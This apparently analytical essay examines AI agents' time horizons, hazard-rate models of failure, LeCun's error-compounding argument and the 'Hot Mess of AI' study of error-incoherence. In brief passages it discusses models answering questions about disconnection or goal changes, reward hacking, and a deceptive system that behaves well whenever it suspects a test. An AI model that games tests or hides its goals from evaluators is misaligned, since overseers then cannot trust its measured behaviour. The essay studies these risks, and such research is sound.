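Random noise is a reasonable explanation for one agent whose ratio of 80% to 50% horizon falls below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts, but other agents' ratios fall below it too. The updated version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 give a ratio of 0.09. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistician's forecasting post, reports that METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50%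 horizon is at least 16 hours, so its ratio is at most 0.19. Random noise should put some agents above 0.32, so the exponential curve is probably too steep. Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026 and argued, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk of failure falls during a task.

### Longer horizons without firmer goals

If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the half-life doubles every seven months, and so do T80, T99 and every other horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a hazard rate of about 1.2% per minute of human time, while one with a half-life of 16 hours has a rate of about 0.07%. A sixteenfold fall in the hazard rate could therefore account for all the growth in time horizons since early 2025, with no change in how agents relate to their goals.

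This argument still works if the hazard rate is not constant, though the arithmetic changes. Forethought claims that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task multiplies every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the success curve. That is true of a constant hazard but not in general. If the hazard falls over the course of a task, as Ord later reported, halving it at every point makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. A uniform cut in the hazard could therefore still explain the growth in horizons at every success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that T50 doubled every 207 days and T80 every 204 days, and a uniform cut would produce such similar doubling times whether the hazard is constant or falls during a task. The match holds for the long-run trend but not for every pair of models, as the comparison of Claude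 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

The hazard might also fall simply because the agent has learned more abilities, without any change in how well it keeps to a goal. A long task can require dozens of separate abilities, such as reading an unfamiliar file format or setting up a database. An agent that lacks 2% of the abilities such tasks require, and fails whenever it needs a missing one, would complete tasks with about 34 requirements half of the time. If training on more examples reduced the missing share to 1%, it could complete tasks with about 69 requirements at the same rate.

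But losing track of the goal is one way to fail, so the hazard rate includes that risk. At a constant hazard, an agent with a T50 of 16 hours has about a 4% chance of failing from any cause in each hour of human time. On tasks where losing the goal would cause a failure, the agent can't be losing it more often than that. For an agent with a T50 of one hour, the limit is 50%, which is too high to be informative. The growth in horizons has therefore ruled out the possibility that the best recent agents often fail by losing track of the goal, at least on METR's tasks, but it hasn't shown that earlier agents did.

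### Why a good fit does not establish the mechanism

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence about how agents fail. If success falls exponentially with task length, tasks may be chains of many subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task. He added that agents at the time were probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Otherwise, a failed subtask would often have delayed the attempt rather than ended it.

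A constant hazard is weaker evidence of poor recovery than it seems, because an agent that recovers well also has a constant hazard if its rate of unrepaired errors stays steady. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never repairs one has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. A second agent makes errors just as often but repairs 90% of them before they do lasting harm, so only 0.1% of its steps cause failure and it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. A third agent that makes errors on 0.1% of steps and repairs none has the same exponential success curve as the second.

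The assumption of independent steps also fits badly with the close agreement between GPT-5's repeated runs. If failures were random, nearly every task near its T50 would have produced both successes and failures across runs, but only about a third did. Some of those tasks seem to have been harder for GPT-5 than others of the same length, and averaging over all of them can still make its failures look steady and random.

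Ord acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote, where he wrote that some tasks are probably easier than others per minute of human time, and that averaging over them could hide a constant hazard within each task. Zhao (2026) shows more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that when tasks of equal human time differ in difficulty, the same success curve can come from tasks on which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises. Measuring the curve more precisely would not settle which of these is happening.

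Ord left open whether his model would work on other tasks, and a test with a different collection gave mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The long tasks were about four times as long, so the compounding rule predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed 22%. The average over all ten models was 76.3% on short tasks. Applying the rule to that average predicts roughly 34% on long tasks, but the models averaged 50.5%. The average did not fall further on the very long tasks, where it was 52.1%.

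*Beyond pass@1* attributes the faster declines to agents that persist in their mistakes. But under the compounding rule the first error already fails the task, so later errors cannot reduce the success rate further. The paper also reports that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, had 1% of its attempts at short tasks end before it completed the first subtask, compared with 25% at very long tasks. These long tasks appear to have been harder from the start, because if they were simply short tasks with more steps added, attempts at both would be equally likely to end that early.

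The error-rate view does not need Ord's chain of subtasks, which the data do not establish. The data support the more modest claim that newer agents meet fewer things that make them fail per unit of human time.

### LeCun's argument that errors doom long outputs

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had earlier used the compounding rule to argue that autoregressive language models become less reliable as their answers get longer. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture from March 2024, LeCun (2024) assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On his slide, he called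 autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Even a small e makes long outputs very likely to be wrong. If e is 0.1%, half of all 693-token answers are wrong. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would succeed less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

LeCun acknowledged in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that independence between errors is "a very strong assumption". The interviewer asked whether the truth, being well represented in the training data, might pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun thought not. He said developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the set of possible prompts is so large that training can cover only a tiny part of it. Outside that part, he expected models to produce nonsense. This argument, unlike the formula alone, gives a reason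 to think that e would stay well above zero.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra as correct, but holds that whether trained systems make independent errors they cannot recover from needs to be tested by experiment.

The growth of time horizons is evidence against LeCun's conclusion. He gave the Harvard lecture a year after the release of GPT-4, which had a T50 of three and a half minutes. He presented the formula again at New York University in September 2025, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors" on the slide, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. By then GPT-5 had a T50 of more than three and a half hours. By his formula, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens succeeds half of the time only if e is about seven in a million. Either developers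 have reduced the error rate to about that level, or most wrong tokens do not make the answer wrong.

Neither possibility required the redesign LeCun had in mind, in which a system would work out its answer in an abstract form before turning it into text. As far as their developers have disclosed, the agents with the longest time horizons still produce one token at a time.

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. A wrong token therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer, though longer outputs might still be wrong more often on average. LeCun could define e to include only errors from which the model never recovers. His formula would then be easier to defend, but e would depend on how well the model corrects its mistakes, which training can improve.

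His point about unfamiliar prompts has held up better. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, and developers can generate practice problems of that kind in bulk. Long horizons on such tasks do not show that the error rate is low on every kind of task.

### Repairing errors as a form of steering

Someone who thinks that long-task success shows goal pursuit can accept this arithmetic and still object to the word "only", because an agent can lower its hazard rate either by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. The agent above that repaired 90% of its errors had ten times the horizon of the one that repaired none, although both made mistakes equally often. To repair an error, an agent has to detect that things are not as they should be and act to correct them, which is close to what Soares meant by wanting an outcome. A falling error rate in METR's data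 may therefore reflect better steering toward an outcome.

Kwa and colleagues at METR partly support this interpretation. They attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better logical reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. They read the records of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model, and sorted the failures by cause.

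| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating a failed action is a clear case of not adapting to an obstacle, and it went from the most common cause of failure to one of the rarest. But giving up too early rose from about a quarter of failures to half, and an agent that abandons its task isn't pursuing its goal steadily. These figures are also shares of failures, not failure rates. Since o1 completed more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, and a model might give up on a hard task because it has no idea how to continue. With only two models and 63 runs, the table shows that adaptation improved but gives little evidence of how much of the growth in horizons this improvement explains.

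An agent can also make some repairs without pursuing a goal. When a program crashes, the computer prints an error message that often shows the faulty line. An agent that just fixes the error in the latest message will repair many errors without ever comparing its work with the original request. But if it has misread the request and is building the wrong program, no error message will appear. To catch that mistake, it has to compare its work with the outcome it was asked for, and repairs of this kind are much better evidence of goal coherence.

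Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information themselves. This suggests that much of the error recovery in their study was the easier kind, where feedback from the environment exposes the mistake. The agents they studied date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check their own work more thoroughly. A time horizon doesn't measure this, because a run that succeeds after the agent corrects a misread request counts the same as one where the agent read the request correctly from the start.

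## The view that failures become less coherent as tasks lengthen

Some researchers think agents' failures become more erratic as tasks lengthen, so that serious accidents are more likely to come from confusion than from the steady pursuit of a goal the user did not ask for. An agent steadily pursuing such a goal should go wrong in much the same way on every attempt, while an erratic agent should go wrong in different ways and may sometimes succeed.

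### Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis and survey

In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He was responding to the argument that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it so single-mindedly that it might overthrow governments in the process. He thought this argument assumed, without evidence, that greater intelligence brings far greater coherence than any person or institution has.

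He doubted the assumption because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, change their goals and undermine their own efforts. When language models misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing another clear goal. Their behaviour depended on small details, such as the wording of a prompt or the seed that determines a model's random choices. He also argued that serving a single goal severely constrains behaviour, and that this constraint should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

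To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. One person both listed organisms and ranked intelligence.

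Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The participants also judged the models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

However, the participants agreed fairly well about intelligence and differed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. The instructions asked both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. One commenter pointed out that an entity can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but a company can have many complicated goals without its parts working against each other. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot and suggested that people may see behaviour as incoherent when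 it is merely too clever for them to follow.

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes the arguments in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* as reasonable but too weak to support its conclusions. A commenter on the essay called its argument obviously wrong. Danger may not depend on this kind of coherence. In another critic's example, an early orca civilisation would be much safer next to a nematode worm than next to a human, even if the worm is more coherent.

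### Separating consistent errors from variable ones

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, two statistical quantities that researchers can measure without asking anyone's opinion. He and four colleagues later built a set of experiments on this idea. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

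A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has the same average squared error, 2,500, as one that is equally likely to read 50 grams too high or too low. The first scale's error is all bias, because its readings are wrong by the same amount every time, while the second's is all variance, because its readings are correct on average.

In these terms, the formula for error-incoherence is

error-incoherence = variance / error

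Hägele and colleagues calculate incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. They keep the model fixed and measure how much its answers to one question change between attempts, whereas statisticians usually study how much a model's predictions change when it is retrained on different data.

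Error-incoherence does not measure how often a model fails, so a model that fails once in a thousand attempts can score higher on it than one that fails half the time.

### Error-incoherence on a pass/fail task

The definition has a surprising consequence for tasks with only two results. The following is arithmetic from the definition and not one of the paper's findings. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that the model succeeds with probability p. The target is 1 and the model's average score is p, so

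bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Dividing the variance by the error gives

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence is therefore just the success rate.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
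| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A model that improves from 50% to 99% on such a task becomes almost twice as "incoherent", although its user would simply find it more dependable. (At 100% there is no error to divide, and the measure is undefined.)

Across many tasks, error-incoherence gives information that the average success rate does not. It is the probability that a second attempt would succeed on a task where the first failed. A model that always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the other half has an error-incoherence of 0, because a retry never helps. A model with a 50% chance on every task has the same average success rate but an error-incoherence of 0.5. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks near its time horizon, always succeeded on a third, never succeeded on a third and had mixed results on the rest, which would give an error-incoherence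 of about 0.17.

Under this interpretation, high error-incoherence means that failures often go away when the model tries again, so they probably don't come from a settled intention to do something else. Low error-incoherence means that failures persist, which could be because the model has such an intention or because it lacks a necessary skill.

### How the researchers measured it

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The most capable agents of 2026 have much longer time horizons than any of these models.

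The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. The researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. To test how many samples they needed, they drew repeatedly from 100 answers per question by o3-mini. The overall estimates of bias and variance settled at around 30 samples, but estimates for individual questions did not necessarily settle.

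The researchers asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models to give a probability for each possible answer, so that a model could express doubt without switching between answers. They based their main measure of error on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Bias compares the model's average answer with the correct one, and variance compares its individual answers with its average. A model that gave each of four options a 25% chance on every attempt would therefore have a large error but no variance. The researchers also used the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between probabilities, and found similar patterns.

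When a question has several possible answers, error-incoherence depends on how a model's wrong answers are spread as well as on its success rate. Two models might each choose the right one of four answers on a quarter of their attempts. If the first always chooses the same wrong answer on its other attempts, its error-incoherence under the Brier score is 0.25. If the second spreads its other attempts evenly over the three wrong answers, its error-incoherence is 0.5.

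To study longer tasks, the researchers used 500 software repairs from SWE-bench. Each agent attempted every repair 30 times, with limits of 250 messages and one hour. After each run, the researchers recorded which unit tests passed. Unit tests are small programs that each check one aspect of the code. The pass/fail arithmetic applies to each test, so if an agent breaks a previously working feature in one run out of 30, the error-incoherence on that test is about 0.97.

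The researchers also asked models about safety-related matters, such as accepting changes to their goals or being disconnected. Some questions were multiple-choice and others were open-ended. For the open-ended answers, a separate model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how much these lists varied.

### Longer attempts and more variable errors

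Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, and coding tasks by the number of actions, then divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model on GPQA and SWE-bench. Among the coding agents, o3-mini started lowest and rose most steeply. Free-form answers to safety questions generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer. On one question about being disconnected, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt.

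The models' accuracy also fell as their reasoning lengthened, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, while average accuracy was similar in both groups. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between questions because both groups contain attempts at the same problems.

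Longer reasoning may accompany inconsistency without causing it, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer on every question, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4. If length were the problem, a larger budget should have increased incoherence. However, they also cite Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who made models reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" and found that their answers became more variable. The effect of longer reasoning may therefore depend on what the model does with it.

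Hägele and colleagues suggest that bigger budgets help because models learn to backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often "Wait" appeared in its reasoning, but the results did not settle whether this is the reason. On GPQA, the word's frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence, and on MMLU, errors were more variable where the word was more common.

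### Larger models

Sohl-Dickstein's original hypothesis was about intelligence, not task length, and the results on intelligence are much less consistent. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe this rise as noisy. They judged a question's difficulty by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about it.

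Error-incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model's squared bias and variance are both 0.20, and a larger model's are 0.05 and 0.10. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This seems to have happened on the hardest questions, where bias shrank faster than variance.

The researchers found a similar pattern for Qwen3 on GPQA and for Google's Gemma3 models, but Meta's Llama3 models showed no such increase on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

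In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than others. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and were trained on 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The researchers then ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

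This experiment comes closer than the others to testing goal coherence, because an agent that pursues an outcome should reach it from many starting points. The models chose every step without randomness, so the variance came from differences between starting points, not repeated runs. Larger models followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the target. But their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

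That result is less relevant to dangerous goals than it sounds. Every training example showed a path towards the correct target, so the models had no opportunity to learn a different goal that produced the same results in training. Soares and others worry that models will learn such a goal.

### Averaging several attempts

If errors vary between attempts, combining the attempts should cancel many of the errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For a model whose error was half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers would reduce error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03.

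An agent can't average its actions so easily. It can't repeat an action like sending an email 32 times and average the results, and it may be unable to return to the earlier state after deleting a file. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help too. If they are right, error-incoherence depends partly on the scaffold, and engineers could reduce it without changing the model's goals.

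### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that this name invites readers to confuse a ratio of errors with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken program that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent. RobertM asked why the second result should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue goals contrary to their interests.

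One of the researchers replied that such a model does seem to be in a much better position. If it pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, that goal would probably change from run to run and over time. This is a reasonable inference about the failures the researchers measured. But a very low error rate mostly means that the model does what the test rewards. It does not show how the model would behave in situations the test did not cover.

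Another of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract that the ICLR conference lists keeps the original term. Hägele and colleagues also changed their blog post, which had said that scale does not imply "supercoherence", to say that scale does not imply more coherent errors.

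RobertM also objected to the abstract's emphasis on larger models becoming more incoherent, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. Even for Gemma3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. A researcher answered that two of the paper's three main comparisons link greater intelligence to greater incoherence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the small trained optimisers, and the third, which uses language models, had mixed results. RobertM's criticism of the claim about size therefore seems correct. It does not affect the finding about length, which RobertM thought the paper could have reported honestly by itself.

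### Other explanations for the results

The finding about length could have gone the other way, although one commenter considered it trivial. The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, but there is no reason for a model to become more intent on a wrong goal when a task is harder, so variance must make up more of the error. But the measure counts every consistent mistake as bias, whatever its cause, and a model that lacks the knowledge to solve hard problems will fail on them consistently. On a single pass/fail task, greater difficulty lowers error-incoherence because it lowers the success rate.

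A more serious objection is that longer attempts at a question may produce more varied answers than shorter ones because of the question itself, whatever model is answering. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, whereas a long argument can be found for almost any of them. Coding may have a similar explanation, since an agent that takes more actions usually changes more of the program and has more ways to break it. The experiments show that longer attempts have more variable errors, but they don't rule out these explanations, so they don't establish that models lose coherence as they work.

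Another critic accepts the finding but thinks that it combines three kinds of failure:

- The agent had the relevant information early on but no longer uses it thousands of tokens later.
- The agent never looked for information that it could easily have found, such as by asking a question.
- The agent understood the situation and chose badly, because its values are wrong or give no clear answer.

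The critic proposes a way to distinguish failures caused by missing information from those caused by the agent's values. Researchers could repeat the failed runs and restate the important information just before the bad decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. If it still fails, they could give it an explicit way to ask for more information. Any failures that persist would point to a problem with its values.

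The critic expects lost information to explain most of the increase in error-incoherence with task length, but has not tested this. The cause matters for interpreting time horizons because different failures can produce the same error-incoherence. An agent that has lost track of the original request lacks goal coherence, while one that neglects to check a fact may be pursuing the right goal carelessly.

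Variation can also be part of a good strategy. A poker player who always bluffed in the same situations would soon lose to an attentive opponent, so strong players are deliberately unpredictable. One commenter worried that the measure would classify such play as noise. Hägele and colleagues' tasks mostly avoid this problem because they have fixed correct results, but it would arise if researchers applied the measure to negotiation or competition.

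### What the experiments could not detect

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where the target is well defined, such as a correct answer or a set of unit tests. Their method therefore has limited use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They also did not investigate why error-incoherence rises.

The researchers further divide bias into the difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second difference was negligible in their tasks. However, they worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the second difference would come to dominate as more capable models eliminated the other errors. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its results.

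Critics thought the paper also assumed that AI systems would not be deceptive. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive system would consistently cause an outcome people do not want, which would show up as bias. That would be true if the test included situations where the system acted on its hidden goal. But a system that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would show no bias, and its occasional honest mistakes would make it look erratic but harmless.

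The researchers also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning each state leads to the next according to fixed rules, and only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM quoted an answer in which Claude Opus 4.5 observed that systems able to produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, yet training finds them. A researcher agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property, including the pursuit of goals.

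But developers are already working hard to make AI systems better at finishing long tasks. The researcher also argues that developers try to reduce total error without particularly trying to change how much of it is bias and how much is variance. That is probably right, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining errors to be mostly variance.

### How horizons can grow while failures become less consistent

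Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If its capability grew tenfold while that fraction halved, it would still be five times as effective. Agents could then complete much longer tasks despite being less coherent.

A pass/fail example shows how the same thing can happen with error-incoherence. The numbers are invented, and each row describes 100 tasks.

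| Agent and tasks | Always succeeds | Succeeds half the time | Never succeeds | Success rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, four-hour tasks | 18 | 4 | 78 | 20% | 0.01 |
| Newer agent, four-hour tasks | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Newer agent, one-hour tasks | 88 | 4 | 8 | 90% | 0.10 |

The newer agent has a T50 of more than four hours, while the older agent's is shorter. Yet when the newer agent fails a four-hour task, a retry would succeed a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in 80 for the older agent. The newer agent's failures are less consistent on four-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, as the view predicts. It sometimes completes many tasks that the older agent never does, which lengthens its time horizon and makes its failures more variable.

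This pattern has a limit when each attempt is scored only as a pass or fail on the whole task, because error-incoherence can then never exceed the average success rate. At a length where an agent completes 10% of tasks, it can be at most 0.10, and on tasks far beyond the agent's abilities it must approach zero because nearly every attempt fails. Under this scoring, variance therefore can't account for most of an agent's error on tasks longer than its T50. Hägele and colleagues could observe higher values because they scored individual unit tests and answers with several options.

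On other benchmarks, too, agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on another. According to *Beyond pass@1*, GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail customer-service tasks in τ-bench when given one attempt, but only 25% of them eight times out of eight. More than half of its successes therefore came on tasks that it would fail at least once in eight attempts. If it had an independent 61% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of tasks, so the tasks also differed greatly in how hard they were for it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that 22.5% of model-task combinations on Toolathlon, another tool-use benchmark, had both successes and failures. These figures do not compare short tasks with long ones, but they show that a success rate can hide many failures that a second attempt might avoid.

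Error-incoherence describes only errors, which is its most important limitation as evidence about goal pursuit. One of the researchers noted that it is separate from how self-consistent a model's successful runs are. An agent might steadily pursue the requested outcome in every successful run and fail the others for various accidental reasons. If it completed tasks in order to pursue some further goal, those successes would add nothing to either bias or variance.

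## Does the risk of failure change during a task?

If an agent's failures came at random, its hazard rate would stay constant throughout a task. A falling rate would suggest that the agent becomes more reliable as it learns how the program is organised, finds out which commands work and corrects its early misunderstandings. A rising rate would suggest that it loses its way as its mistakes pile up and the original request gets further back in the run.

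These are only clues, because the hazard could also fall if the hardest step of most tasks comes early, or rise if it comes late. Analysts also disagree about which pattern METR's data contain. Two concluded in early 2026 that the hazard falls during a task. A preprint from November 2026 argues that the success curve cannot show this, and that other evidence in the same data suggests, if anything, that the hazard rises.

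### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

The simplest way to let the hazard rate change is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. It adds one number, the shape parameter k, to the constant-hazard formula:

success = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

When k = 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. Each doubling of the time since the start multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(k − 1), so the rate falls by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and doubles if k is 2.

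For an agent with a T50 of one hour and a k of 0.6, half of all runs fail in the first hour. The share of surviving runs that fail is 30% in the second hour, 25% in the third, and 22% in the fourth.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results in a blog post. According to Zhao, he found a k of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks. METR's own figures give similar values. Its 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which on a Weibull curve corresponds to a k of between about 0.63 and 0.82.

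Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate he had proposed nine months earlier. Ord was convinced because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. He did not rely on the closeness of the fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as the special case with one.

Ord also noticed that k had barely changed as models improved, with values clustering around 0.6. Nearly all of the growth in time horizons came from changes in the curve's other parameter, its scale, which lowered the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task. If the fits describe what happens during a run, newer agents are less likely to fail at every stage, but their risk of failure falls no faster, proportionally, during a task than it did for older agents. That would favour the view that longer horizons reflect fewer errors over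 the view that agents have become better at steering.

### Three curves with the same time horizon

METR's own formula is another curve with two adjustable numbers. Statisticians call it log-logistic, and it can also be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

where the slope β is METR's b divided by ln 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a b of about 0.70, has a β of almost exactly 1. Read as a survival curve, it has a hazard rate that falls throughout if β is 1 or less. If β is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls.

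The table compares three curves for an agent with a T50 of one hour.

| Curve | T80 | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours | T99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 6% | 0.002% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 20% | 3% | 3 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 20% | 6% | 36 seconds |

Results on four-hour tasks would easily distinguish the constant hazard curve from the Weibull and log-logistic curves, but not those two from each other, since they differ mostly on very short tasks. On 36-second tasks, the Weibull curve predicts failure about 4% of the time and the log-logistic curve 1%.

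Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Ord still leans towards the Weibull, which he considers more plausible before looking at any data. He estimates that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

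Pranay Mahendrakar draws a similar conclusion in *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites. According to its subtitle, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is right, but every forecast of high reliability does. Mahendrakar also argues that the rival accounts describe different levels of the same data, so one may be true of single steps and another of averages over many tasks. He recommends running each task repeatedly and publishing how success rates vary from task to task.

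### Why the human curve falls more slowly

The human k of 0.37 is well below that of any leading model. If a person and an agent both have a T50 of one hour, the person therefore does worse on short tasks and better on long ones. With a k of 0.37, the success rate is about 70% on ten-minute tasks and 14% on 16-hour tasks, compared with 79% and 3% for a k of 0.6.

Ord noted the difference in a 2025 paper, before anyone had fitted a Weibull curve. People completed about half of the METR tasks that were an hour and a half long. If their hazard rate were constant, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.37 gives 22%.

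One possible reason is that people are better at fixing earlier parts of a task that went wrong. Ord thought this would be an important result because it would point to a weakness in how developers currently build AI systems. It would also suggest that people stick to a goal in a way that agents do not, since someone who goes back to fix an earlier part is still working toward the final result.

But Ord gave a more mundane explanation in the same paper. Each agent's curve describes one model, whereas the human curve averages over people of different ability. Suppose each person has a constant hazard rate, but some people have a much higher rate than others. Those with high rates fail early, so nearly everyone who finishes a long task has a low rate. The average success rate then falls more slowly with task length than it would under a single constant hazard rate, even though nobody becomes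 less likely to fail as the work goes on.

Researchers cannot easily find out which explanation is right by giving a person the same task again, because the person would remember the first attempt, whereas an agent can start afresh every time.

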